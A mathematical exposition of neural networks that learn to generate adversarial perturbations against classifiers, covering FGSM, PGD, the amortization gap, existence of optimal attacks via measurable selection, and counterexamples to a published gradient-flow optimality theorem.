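# Theoretical guarantees for neural networks that generate adversarial inputs

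## Attack networks and the guarantees one could ask of them

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an electricity meter's readings, to one of several classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows such a network's internals can make it misclassify an input by changing the input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The altered input is called an adversarial input. In the standard attacks, the attacker runs a new calculation on the classifier for every input. Since 2017 researchers have also trained a second neural network, called an attack network, to output the harmful change in a single pass. Experiments can test whether attack networks work, but proving that they must work, and how well, is a mathematical problem that involves several smaller questions.

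As a made-up example, consider a classifier that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It computes a score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, converts it to a probability for class 1, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and predicts class 1 when $s$ is positive. The loss measures how badly the classifier did on an input whose true label $y$ is known. Here the loss is the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ if $y = 1$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ if $y = 0$. For the input $(0.6, 0.5)$ with label 1, the score is 0.3, so the prediction is correct, and the loss is 0.554.

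Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1. This limit, the budget $\varepsilon$, bounds the max norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest absolute value of any entry in the change $\delta$. The other common choice of norm is the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$. The change $(-0.1, +0.1)$ lowers the score to $-0.2$, which makes the classifier answer wrongly, and raises the loss to 0.798. No other change within the budget raises the loss more, since the score can fall by at most $3 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

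### Attacks that compute a gradient for each input

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds that change with one gradient calculation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate grows; at the example point it is about $(-1.28, 0.85)$. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every coordinate by the full budget:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big),$$

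where $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ the loss. The derivation, which *A3T* (2018) gives in two lines, replaces the loss near $x$ with a straight-line approximation. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of the gradient determine which corner. For logistic regression, which is what the made-up classifier is, nothing gets lost in the approximation: Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, confirm that FGSM gives the exact best change there.

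Deep networks are nonlinear, so a single straight-line step can miss the worst change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps, which aim to increase the loss despite the method's name. After each step, it moves back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the budget, then recomputes the gradient. $T$ steps require $T$ backward passes through the classifier for every input attacked. PGD is a strong attack, but it is not guaranteed in general to find the worst change, because the loss surface can have several peaks and PGD may reach one that isn't the highest. An experiment that compares an attack network with PGD therefore measures the network's gap to PGD, which can be smaller than its gap to the true optimum.

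### One change per input, or one rule for all of them

FGSM and PGD both chase the pointwise best attack, the change that gives the highest loss for one particular input and label. An attack network chases something else. It is a single rule that has to serve for every input, so its training rewards it for the average. Side by side, the two objectives are

$$\delta^*(x,y) \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \quad \text{separately for each } (x,y),$$

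$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\, \ell\big(f(x + a(x,y)), y\big).$$

In the second line, $a$ is an attack function, a rule that assigns a change to every input and label. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the available attack functions, all of which stay within the budget for every input and label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over real-world inputs and labels. Haldar and Song define the quantities in both lines and use the second as a proxy for the first.

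The second objective can never exceed the average of the first, since no rule can beat the worst case at any input. The two are equal if $\mathcal{A}$ contains a rule that makes the best choice at almost every input. If $\mathcal{A}$ consists of neural networks of a fixed size, it may not contain such a rule. Hamm and Mehra (2017) make the same point about their attack network in *Machine vs Machine*. Its possible outputs are a subset of all possible attacks, and its architecture determines how large that subset is.

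### From 2017 to GENADA

Baluja and Fischer published *Adversarial Transformation Networks* in March 2017. Each of their networks took an image and returned an altered one meant to produce one particular wrong answer, so they trained ten networks, one for each handwritten digit.

In August, Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, fed a network only 100 random numbers, so its output could not depend on the image. The network produced universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. In December, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, used a similar method with ten random numbers and added a training term that rewards variety among the patterns. The same month, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, used similar architectures to generate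 image-specific perturbations from the image and universal ones from a fixed random pattern. Hamm and Mehra gave their network the true label as well as the image, by analogy with FGSM, which also uses the label. They considered this optional but thought it could make training easier.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which adds a third network to distinguish altered images from real ones. Later work varied more in purpose than in method. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) puts a small noise-fed generator inside a classifier's training loop, where it produces attacks with little computation to harden the classifier against them. Haldar and Song (2023) argued that theory had not kept up with the algorithms and set out to prove approximation and convergence results. Most recently, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and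 colleagues, August 2026) trains attack networks against two-class time-series classifiers and proves a bound on how far the network falls short of the best attack. The network receives the series without its label.

The inputs deserve attention because they cap what the network can do, however large it is and however long it trains.

| Input to the attack network | What the change can depend on | Classifier needed in use? | Example |
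|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing about the input | No | Hayes and Danezis; Mopuri and colleagues |
| The input alone | The input, but not its label | No | Poursaeed and colleagues; Baronov and colleagues |
| Input and label | Both | No, but the true label is | Hamm and Mehra |
| Input and the classifier's hidden activations | The input and how the classifier processes it | Yes, one forward pass | A variant by Baluja and Fischer |
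| Input and the loss gradient | The input, and the label through the gradient | Yes, forward and backward pass | A learned relative of FGSM |

In the made-up classifier, the best change is $(-0.1, +0.1)$ for label 1 and $(+0.1, -0.1)$ for label 0, wherever the input lies. Suppose both labels occur equally often at $(0.6, 0.5)$. An attacker who sees the label can reach an average loss of 0.985 at that point, while one who does not must use the same change for both labels and can reach at most 0.771. If the input determines the label, as a clear photograph of a dog does, the attack network could in principle infer the label and do as well as an attacker who sees it.

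Noise-fed networks face a stricter limit. Drawing the pattern at random cannot raise the average loss above that of the best single fixed pattern, so the noise adds variety but not strength. The term "universal" can be misleading here. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) also applies it to image-fed generators, because a trained generator works on any image. Such a generator can still change each image differently, so this is a much weaker restriction than requiring the same change for every image.

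### Holding the network to its budget

A neural network's raw output can be of any size, so something has to enforce the limit. Mopuri and colleagues and Baronov and colleagues both use a scaled hyperbolic tangent,

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)),$$

where $G$ is the network. The function tanh squeezes any number into the interval between $-1$ and $1$, so every entry of $\delta$ lands between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It never quite reaches the ends. If $G$ outputs $(-2, 2)$ in the running example, the change is $(-0.0964, 0.0964)$ and the loss is 0.788, against 0.798 at the corner. Baronov and colleagues therefore swap tanh for the sign function once training is over, which uses the whole budget. They cannot do so during training because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and passes no gradient back. It does mean that the network they deploy computes a different function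 from the one they optimized.

Clipping cuts every entry of the change that exceeds $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$. For the max norm, this is the same as projecting onto the nearest permitted point. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a training loop in which, at every step, the generator produces an unbounded altered image and a projection then brings it within the budget. Poursaeed and colleagues instead rescale the whole change by $\min(1, \varepsilon/\|G(x)\|_p)$, which works for any norm. With a max-norm budget of 0.1, clipping turns a raw change of $(0.2, 0.05)$ into $(0.1, 0.05)$, while rescaling turns it into $(0.1, 0.025)$ and leaves more of the budget unused. Most of these methods also clip the altered image to keep pixel values in their valid range.

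Some early networks were trained without a hard limit on the size of the change. Baluja and Fischer penalized the distance between the original image and the modified one, and AdvGAN's objective penalizes changes larger than a chosen size. A penalty discourages large changes but does not rule them out. Both objectives defined earlier assume a strict budget, so a theorem about them does not automatically cover a network trained with a penalty.

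### Access in training and access in use

Attack networks usually need access to the classifier during training but not in use, though writers often advertise them as needing none. In the usual procedure, each training step sends an altered input through the classifier, computes the loss, and passes the gradient back through the classifier's layers to the weights of the attack network. The classifier's own weights stay frozen. This requires white-box access, that is, knowledge of the classifier's architecture and weights. Hayes and Danezis also assume that the attacker has the classifier's training data. Xiao and colleagues gave the name semi-whitebox to attacks that need the classifier only during training.

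GENADA's problem statement describes a black-box scenario, in which the attacker cannot compute the classifier's gradients. However, its main training procedure computes them at every step, so only the finished network fits that description. Baronov and colleagues also offer a second procedure that requires less gradient access. They run an iterative version of FGSM on the training set once, store the resulting changes, and train the network to imitate them.

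An attacker who can only send queries and read the answers may train a substitute classifier on those answers and attack that. Xiao and colleagues alternate between training the substitute and training the attack network, querying the real classifier on each new batch of altered inputs so that the substitute stays accurate on the inputs the attack network produces. Any guarantee then applies to the substitute, and extending it to the real classifier requires knowing how much the two differ. If their losses differ by at most $\tau$ at every point the attacker can reach, then the shortfall against the real classifier exceeds the shortfall against the substitute by at most $2\tau$. Query access alone does not give a value for $\tau$.

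### The amortization gap

Training an attack network costs a good deal once, and each attack afterwards costs very little. The attacker may pay for this in strength. The amortization gap is the size of that payment: the average loss under the pointwise best attack minus the average loss under the attack network. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the attack function $a_\theta$,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\, \ell\big(f(x + a_\theta(x,y)), y\big).$$

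It is never negative, and a gap of zero is the best anyone could ask for. To see where a gap comes from, let $V^*$ be the first term, $\theta^\circ$ the best weights for the given architecture, $\hat\theta$ the weights that do best on the $n$ training examples, and $\theta_k$ the weights that training delivers after $k$ steps. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}(\theta_k) = \underbrace{V^* - J(\theta^\circ)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{J(\theta^\circ) - J(\hat\theta)}_{\text{finite data}} + \underbrace{J(\hat\theta) - J(\theta_k)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

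The approximation error comes from the architecture and its inputs, so neither more data nor longer training will reduce it. The 0.214 that the label-blind attacker lost above is an example. The finite-data error arises because the network trains on a sample, and the rule that does best on the sample may not do best on the full distribution. The optimization error arises because gradient methods may stop short of the weights that best fit the sample. This error can be negative, since weights that fit the sample less tightly sometimes do better on fresh inputs. Mopuri and colleagues in effect rely on this when they stop training at the point where the network does best on 1,000 held-out images.

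Each error needs its own kind of theorem, and all of these theorems depend on whether a best attack exists for the network to approximate. Few papers address both the existence of a best attack and all three errors. GENADA's theorem, for example, has terms for approximation and optimization but none for finite data, because it uses the exact average $J$, which cannot be computed from a sample. When the classifier is also being trained, as in the games studied by Hamm and Mehra and by Haldar and Song, the target against which all three errors are measured also changes.

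A small gap also does not guarantee that the attack network is effective. If the classifier is robust, even the pointwise best attack achieves little, and so does a network that matches it perfectly. A higher average loss also does not always mean more errors. With two classes and cross-entropy, the classifier errs when the loss exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A rule that brings the losses on two inputs to 0.70 and 0.70 causes two errors, while a rule that brings them to 0.60 and 3.00 causes only one, despite the higher average loss.

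### Terms that the theorems use

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The score in the running example is Lipschitz with constant 5 in the max norm, because moving each coordinate by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.5.

A function is smooth with constant $L$ if its gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, which means its slope cannot change abruptly. The loss in the example is smooth with $L = 3.25$ in the Euclidean norm. Many deep networks are not smooth because they use the ReLU function $\max(0, u)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Baronov and colleagues concede that such networks violate their smoothness assumption and appeal to smoother substitutes for ReLU.

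A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be a maximum, a minimum, or a saddle point, which is a maximum along some directions and a minimum along others. A local maximum is at least as high as everything near it. A global maximum, which is the goal under both objectives, is at least as high as everything in the permitted set. Hamm and Mehra admit that with deep networks one can in practice find only local solutions. PGD performs gradient ascent over changes to one input, whereas training performs it over the network's weights, so reaching a maximum in training is by itself little evidence that the network finds a maximum for any given input. With a budget, the best change often lies on the edge of the permitted set, where the gradient need not be zero. In the running example, the gradient is not zero anywhere.

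For the sets of vectors considered here, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The set of changes with max norm at most 0.1 is compact, unlike the set with max norm strictly below 0.1 or the set of possible outputs of $0.1\tanh(G(x))$. If the norm must be strictly below 0.1, the running example has no best change, because whichever one the attacker picks, a slightly larger one does more harm.

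## Whether a best attack exists and one function can carry it out

The amortization gap compares an attack network with the pointwise best attack, which may not exist, as the running example with a strict limit on the norm showed. Even if every input has a best change, a network can imitate those changes only if a single well-behaved function produces them all. Standard theorems prove that the best attack and such a function exist under mild conditions, but they give no practical way to find the attack. Haldar and Song tried to prove that following the loss gradient leads to it, but a one-dimensional example reveals a flaw in their proof.

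### A maximum for every input

For a fixed input $x$ with label $y$, if the loss is continuous in the input and the set of permitted changes is compact, then some permitted change maximizes the loss. Some sequence of permitted changes has losses that approach the least upper bound. The budget keeps the sequence bounded, so a subsequence converges to some change $\delta^*$, which is permitted because the set includes its boundary. By continuity, the loss at $\delta^*$ equals the least upper bound.

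This argument doesn't need smoothness, so it applies to ReLU classifiers with cross-entropy loss. It also holds when pixel values must stay in their valid range, because the permitted set is then smaller but still compact.

If the loss is not continuous, a best attack may not exist. Suppose the loss equals the input for inputs below 0.6 and is zero from 0.6 onwards. An attacker who starts at 0.55 with a budget of 0.1 can reach losses of 0.59, 0.599 and so on, but never 0.6. If the loss were 0.6 at an input of 0.6, the maximum would exist. Functions that take the higher value at every jump are called upper semicontinuous, and they also attain their maximum on a compact set. The zero-one loss, which is 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise, always has a maximum because it takes only two values.

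Some attack networks train with a penalty on large changes instead of a hard budget, so the set of possible changes is unbounded. The penalized loss still has a maximum if the penalty eventually outgrows the loss. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the maximum over all of space is attained for each data point, and then that one measurable map attains it for all of them.

### One function for all inputs

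In the made-up classifier with score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$ and budget 0.1, each pair of input and label has exactly one best change. If the classifier also takes a third coordinate that it ignores, each pair has infinitely many best changes, because the third entry of the change can be anything from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. An attack function has to pick one of them for every pair, and the picks must make the function measurable. Roughly, this means that for any ordinary region of outputs, the inputs that the function maps into it form a set with a well-defined probability.

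When several changes to an input do equal harm, choosing among them arbitrarily does not affect the loss at that input. But the resulting function might not be measurable. The altered inputs might then have no probability distribution, and no sequence of neural networks could converge to the function at almost every input, because such limits are always measurable.

Under two conditions, the measurable maximum theorem guarantees that the worst-case loss is a measurable function of the input and label, and that some measurable rule picks a best change for each input and label. The loss must be continuous in the change and measurable in the input and label. The set of permitted changes must be compact and nonempty and must vary measurably with the input; a fixed budget trivially meets these requirements. For vectors, one such rule keeps the best changes with the smallest first entry, then those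 among them with the smallest second entry, and so on through the coordinates until one change is left.

In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) apply the theorem to closed balls around each input. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for max-norm budgets using a related result, Aumann's measurable selection principle. The map in the second paper's proof takes both the input and the label.

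It follows that averaging and maximizing can trade places:

$$\max_{a \text{ measurable}} \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x+a(x,y)),y\big) = \mathbb{E} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),$$

where every $a$ stays within the budget and the measurable pick attains the maximum on the left. So if the attacker may use any measurable function of the input and label, the smallest possible amortization gap is zero. Using one rule for all inputs costs nothing in itself.

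Randomness doesn't help the attacker either. Weigand and colleagues consider an attacker who can change the data distribution in any way that moves no probability mass farther than the budget. Such an attacker could split a single input among many altered versions. They prove that a measurable function that picks one altered version of each input is still optimal, because the average loss over an input's altered versions can't exceed the highest loss within the budget.

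If the loss is measurable but not continuous, the worst-case loss may not be measurable. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) explains that this is because the worst case is a supremum over uncountably many changes. The paper also gives conditions under which four definitions of adversarial risk agree, based on the following: the worst case for each input, deterministic attack functions, randomized attack functions, and shifts of the whole distribution.

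*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that if the loss is upper semicontinuous, the worst-case loss is universally measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined average under every data distribution. This holds for random mixtures of classifiers as well as single ones.

Measurability is a minor concern in practice. A trained network errs where one continuous score exceeds another, and the set of inputs within a fixed distance of such a region is always measurable. The zero-one loss of an ordinary network therefore causes no difficulty, even though it is discontinuous.

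### Attack functions that do not see the label

The measurable pick depends on $y$, and in general that dependence cannot be removed. The best change flips with the label both in the made-up classifier and, by Haldar and Song's formula, in two-class logistic regression generally.

A function that sees only $x$ must maximize the loss averaged over the labels that can occur at $x$. The measurable maximum theorem applies to this averaged loss as well, so a best label-blind function exists. It has a lower ceiling:

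$$\mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\,\big|\,x\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The two sides are equal only if, at almost every input, a single change is best for every label that can occur there.

The attacker's average shortfall from not seeing the label depends on how ambiguous the labels are. In the made-up classifier, it was 0.214 at $(0.6, 0.5)$, where both labels were equally likely. If label 1 instead has probability 0.95, the label-blind attacker should always use the change that is best against label 1. In the one case out of twenty where the label is different, the loss is 0.598 instead of 1.171, so the average shortfall is only about 0.029. At a probability of 0.99 it is about 0.006. GENADA's network does not see the class, but its shortfall may therefore be small if the time series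 nearly determines the class.

### Haldar and Song's gradient flow

Measurable selection proves that a best attack function exists, but it doesn't show what the function looks like. The function could be so irregular that a network of reasonable size might be unable to approximate it. Haldar and Song therefore built an attack function by a definite procedure, hoping to show that it is the best attack and is smooth apart from some jumps, which matter for approximation.

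Their construction treats the input as a particle that moves through the space of inputs. Fix the label, and let $F(z) = \ell(f(z), y)$ be the loss at position $z$. The particle starts at the original input $x$ and follows the gradient:

$$\dot z = \nabla F(z),$$

where $\dot z$ is its velocity. Along this path the loss rises at the rate $\|\nabla F(z)\|_2^2$, so it never falls. If there are only finitely many critical points (another name for stationary points), a particle that stays in a bounded region ends up approaching one of them.

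The budget may stop the particle earlier. Haldar and Song handle the edge with a projection matrix $P(z)$:

$$\dot z = P(z)\,\nabla F(z).$$

Inside the budget, $P$ leaves the gradient unchanged. On the edge of a Euclidean ball, it removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the surface, so the particle slides along the surface until the gradient has no component along it. With a max-norm budget, the permitted set is a box, and $P$ sets the gradient to zero in each coordinate that has used its full budget. The loss still never falls, because the projected gradient never points against the original gradient.

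The made-up classifier shows the two phases. For label 1, the loss gradient is everywhere proportional to $(-3, 2)$. Starting from $(0.6, 0.5)$, the change in the first coordinate reaches its limit of $-0.1$ when the second coordinate has risen by only 0.067. Then only the second coordinate moves, until it has risen by 0.1. The particle stops at the corner $(-0.1, +0.1)$, which is the best change.

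Saddle points need separate treatment, because a particle that arrives exactly at one stays there although the loss could still rise. At a saddle point $\eta$, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The eigenvector $\nu_\eta$ with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the loss curves upward most steeply. Haldar and Song add a push in that direction near each saddle point:

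$$\dot z = P(z)\Big[\nabla F(z) + \sum_{\eta} \psi_\eta(z)\,\nu_\eta\Big], \qquad \psi_\eta(z) = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{1}{r^2 - \|z-\eta\|_2^2}\Big).$$

The formula for $\psi_\eta$ holds within distance $r$ of the saddle, and beyond that the push is zero. Finally, the attack is the total displacement once the particle has come to rest:

$$a_{\text{flow}}(x,y) = \lim_{T\to\infty} z(T) - x.$$

Computing an attack this way is impractical because it requires knowing every saddle point of the loss. Haldar and Song acknowledge this and present the construction as an existence argument.

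### Theorem 2.1

Haldar and Song's Theorem 2.1 states that $a_{\text{flow}}$ is the best pointwise attack with budget $\varepsilon$ under these conditions:

- The loss $F$ is almost surely locally $C^2$, meaning that it has continuous second derivatives.
- It has finitely many critical points, all of them non-degenerate, so that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero there.
- Any two critical points are at least $\varepsilon$ apart.
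- The radius $r$ of the push lies strictly between 0 and $\varepsilon$.

Earlier, the paper also assumes, for simplicity, that $F$ is continuously differentiable everywhere and that all its local optima lie in the interior of the input space, the unit cube $[0,1]^D$.

These conditions fit ReLU classifiers badly, although Haldar and Song say their results are for ReLU networks. A ReLU classifier is not continuously differentiable at its kinks, and away from them it maps $D$ inputs to $k$ scores by a linear map plus a constant. When $D$ exceeds $k$, as it does for nearly every image classifier, the input can move in some directions without changing the scores or the loss. Any critical point away from the kinks is then part of a line or plane of critical points, so there are infinitely many of them and they are degenerate. Smoother activation functions avoid the kinks, but finiteness and the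 minimum distance remain hard to check for a deep network.

### PGD and FGSM as step-by-step versions

To run the flow on a computer, one replaces the continuous path by steps of size $\gamma$:

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(z_k + \gamma\,\nabla F(z_k)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is PGD's projection back into the budget. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the length of a step. In the Euclidean norm it is the gradient itself. In the max norm it is the vector of the gradient's signs, which gives

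$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(z_k + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla F(z_k)\big).$$

This is the usual form of PGD for max-norm budgets. A single step from the original input with $\gamma = \varepsilon$ is FGSM. If one measures steps by the sum of absolute values instead, the steepest direction changes only the coordinate with the largest derivative.

Haldar and Song write that the signed steps converge to their continuous flow as $\gamma$ shrinks. They don't, because the signs discard the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and smaller steps do not bring them back. Weigand and colleagues identify the flow that signed steps do approximate. Its velocity satisfies

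$$\dot z \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le 1} \langle v, \nabla F(z)\rangle,$$

so every coordinate with a nonzero derivative moves at speed one. In the made-up classifier, both coordinates now reach the corner at the same moment, whereas under Haldar and Song's flow the first arrives well ahead of the second. FGSM is one Euler step of the signed flow, with step size $\varepsilon$.

Weigand and colleagues also prove convergence, assuming that the loss has a Lipschitz continuous gradient. If the iteration stops before its steps could add up to more than the budget, clipping is never needed, and the result holds for several norms with steps adapted to each. For runs that continue after reaching the edge of the budget, they prove convergence only for the max norm. Under that norm, taking a signed step and then clipping is the same as choosing, among the steps that stay within the budget, the one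 that is best under a linear approximation of the loss. This equivalence fails for Euclidean budgets.

Convergence holds only along some sequence of shrinking step sizes, because the signed flow can have several paths from the same starting point. For instance, if the loss depends on $x_1$ alone, the second coordinate can stay still or drift without affecting how fast the loss rises.

The two flows can also end in different places. For example, the loss $v^2 + 4uv - u^2$ plus a constant has a saddle point at the origin. When both flows start at $u = 1$, $v = -0.8$ with a max-norm budget of 1.5, Haldar and Song's flow, with a small push radius such as 0.5, passes the saddle on one side and ends at $(-0.5, -2.3)$, where the loss is 13.2 higher than at the start. The signed flow passes on the other side and stops at $(1.4, 0.7)$, where the loss is only 6.0 higher. The ordinary gradient does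 better in this constructed case, but nothing ensures that in general. Because the endpoints can differ this much, a theorem about one flow provides little information about attacks that follow the other.

Haldar and Song suggest that PGD avoids saddle points in practice because it works on random batches of data, which add noise. When the classifier is fixed, however, the other inputs in a batch normally don't affect the gradient for a given input, so batching adds no noise. An attacker can add noise deliberately, but if the noise has constant strength, as in Haldar and Song's random version of the flow, the particle never comes to rest and the limit that defines the attack does not exist.

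### Why "best" does not follow

The proof of Theorem 2.1 checks two sets of conditions at the point where the particle stops. The first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT) conditions require in effect that the gradient be zero or push outward against the edge of the budget. The second-order condition requires the loss to curve downward in the directions where its slope is zero. Together these conditions establish only that the point is a local maximum, but Haldar and Song conclude from them that it is optimal. Proving a global maximum needs a further argument, for example that the loss is concave throughout the permitted set, and the theorem makes no such assumption.

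A constructed loss with a single input shows that the conclusion can be false. Let $t = x - 0.5$ and

$$F = 20 + 180t^2 - 100t^3 - 750t^4.$$

To make this the squared error of a regression model, let the model output $\sqrt{F}$ when the true answer is 0. The derivative is

$$F'(t) = -3000\,t\,(t+0.4)(t-0.3),$$

so the critical points are $t = -0.4$, $0$ and $0.3$. The second derivatives there are $-840$, $360$ and $-630$, which makes the outer two points peaks and the middle one a minimum. With a budget of 0.2, all the conditions listed in the theorem hold. There are three critical points, all non-degenerate, and the closest two are 0.3 apart. A function of one variable has no saddle points in Haldar and Song's sense, so the push never acts. Both peaks also lie inside the unit interval, at $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.8$.

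Now attack the input $x = 0.51$, or $t = 0.01$. The permitted range runs from $t = -0.19$ to $t = 0.21$.

| Position $t$ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.19$ (left edge) | 26.21 | $-58.7$ |
| $0.01$ (original input) | 20.02 | $3.6$ |
| $0.21$ (right edge) | 25.55 | $34.6$ |

The slope at the input is positive, so the particle moves right. It meets no critical point before the edge and stops at 0.21, where the loss is about 25.55. The loss at the left edge is higher, about 26.21. Both edges pass the first-order test because the loss rises in the outward direction at each, and the second-order test has nothing left to check, so the tests do not distinguish between the two edges.

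The minimum distance between critical points doesn't help here, because the competing attacks are not critical points. They lie on the edge of the perturbation budget, where the gradient is not zero.

The flow picks the wrong edge for every $x$ between 0.5 and about 0.517, which is 1.7% of inputs if they are spread evenly over the unit interval. The theorem is therefore false even as a claim about almost every input. On average, the flow's loss is only about 0.014 below the best attack's in this example, but no condition in the theorem keeps that gap small in general.

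A particle that starts exactly at a minimum does even worse. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is zero, and the push acts only near saddle points, so the particle never moves. The loss stays at 20, while a change of $-0.2$ would raise it to 26.8. This case is a counterexample to the proof's claim that the particle can stop inside the budget only at a local maximum. A single input may have probability zero, but the case shows why attackers often start PGD from a random point within the budget.

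Random starts also help when an attack moves toward the wrong edge. From $t = 0.01$, FGSM and PGD both go right and end at 0.21. A starting point drawn uniformly from the permitted range lies to the left of the minimum with probability 0.475, and small steps from there lead to the better edge. With five independent starts, the probability that at least one reaches that edge is about 96%. In high dimensions, where there can be very many local maxima, no such probability can be given without further assumptions.

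A linear classifier with three classes can cause the same trouble as odd polynomials. Suppose the true class always has score 0, and the other two have scores $t - 1.2$ and $-3t - 2.5$. At $t = 0$ the classifier is right, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.324. The gradient there is slightly positive, so with a budget of 1, FGSM, PGD and the flow all move to $t = 1$. The loss rises to 0.600, but the true class still has the highest score. At $t = -1$ the loss is 1.015 and the classifier is wrong. Haldar and Song call FGSM exact for linear models, after working out the cases of linear regression and two-class logistic regression. That is no longer true with three classes, because the scores of the two wrong classes can increase in opposite directions.

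Two details of the flow also need repair, the first of which is how it handles the edge of the budget. The projection ignores the gradient in any coordinate that has used its full budget, even if the gradient later points back inside. An example is the loss $u + 0.1v + 1.5(1-u)v^2$ plus a constant, with the original input at the origin and a max-norm budget of 1. The coordinate $u$ reaches 1 while $v$ is still at about 0.2, and then stays there. The particle ends at $(1, 1)$ with a gain of 1.1, which isn't even a local maximum, because the loss there rises as $u$ decreases. If $u$ could leave the edge, the path would end at $(-1, 1)$ with a gain of 2.1, the most that the budget allows. PGD doesn't have this problem, because it projects the position after each step and lets a coordinate return. To allow the same return, the flow should cancel the gradient at the edge only while it points outward.

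The push at saddle points also fails, because it moves the resting point without removing it. For the loss $u^2 - v^2$ plus a constant, the saddle is at the origin and the push goes in the positive $u$ direction. The particle moves right at the origin, but it still moves left at $u = -r$, where the push has faded to zero. Its velocity must therefore be zero somewhere in between, and for $r = 0.5$ this happens at about $u = -0.009$. A different smooth push of the same kind would also leave a resting point. Around a circle that encloses the saddle and on which the push is zero, the velocity turns through one full rotation, which is impossible if the velocity is nonzero everywhere inside. A similar argument works in higher dimensions.

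Between the old resting point and the new one, the push drives the particle against the gradient, so the loss falls there, contrary to Haldar and Song's remark that the loss never decreases along the path. The push is too small for this to matter much in practice. For a budget of 0.1, the radius must be below 0.1, which makes the push weaker than $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The push is also hardly necessary, because while the particle is inside the budget, plain gradient flow converges to a non-degenerate saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

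The problems with the edge rule and the saddle points can therefore be fixed, but the step from a local to a global maximum can be fixed only under assumptions that deep networks rarely satisfy. Haldar and Song posted the paper in July 2023, and its public listing showed no revised version as of September 2025. Measurable selection proves that a best attack function exists, without using the flow. It is still unproven that the flow produces such a function, which would then have the regularity that Haldar and Song derive for the flow's limit in their Lemma 2.2.

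### Text and other discrete inputs

For text, a best attack always exists because the attacker has finitely many options. If an attacker may replace up to two words in a 20-word sentence, and each replacement comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 19 billion altered sentences, and at least one has the highest loss. Any fixed ordering of the sentences breaks ties. Because there are only countably many possible sentences, every attack function on them is measurable, and the maximum and average can be interchanged as before.

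The gradient flow, however, cannot move between words, because no continuous path connects them. Language models represent words as vectors, and one can compute gradients with respect to these vectors, but a particle that follows such a gradient will usually stop at a point that corresponds to no word. The nearest word may have a much lower loss.

Digital images are discrete too, with 256 brightness levels per color channel in the common format. An attack that may change each value by up to 8 levels has at most 17 choices for that value. The levels lie close together on a line, so treating them as continuous and rounding at the end is a reasonable approximation, though the rounded change may not be the best one allowed.

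## How closely a neural network can approximate the best attack

The best attack function may jump between very different perturbations as the input varies. Networks built from ReLU or tanh units compute only continuous functions, so they cannot reproduce a jump exactly. They can still bring the average loss arbitrarily close to the optimum, because poor performance on a small share of inputs barely changes the average. Network size is a bigger problem, since the width required in Haldar and Song's bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Their proof also needs several repairs.

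### Universal approximation and jumps

The classical result is the universal approximation theorem. It concerns networks whose hidden units all apply the same activation function, such as tanh or ReLU. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, give a version for continuous activation functions: the networks can approximate every continuous function if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. More precisely, for every continuous function $g$, every compact set $K$ of inputs and every tolerance $\alpha > 0$, some network $N$ satisfies

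$$\max_{x \in K} |N(x) - g(x)| \le \alpha.$$

Hornik (1991) proved uniform approximation for continuous activation functions that are bounded and not constant, which covers tanh but not ReLU. Polynomial activation functions do not give uniform approximation, because a network with one hidden layer and an activation function of degree $m$ computes a polynomial of degree at most $m$, however many units it has.

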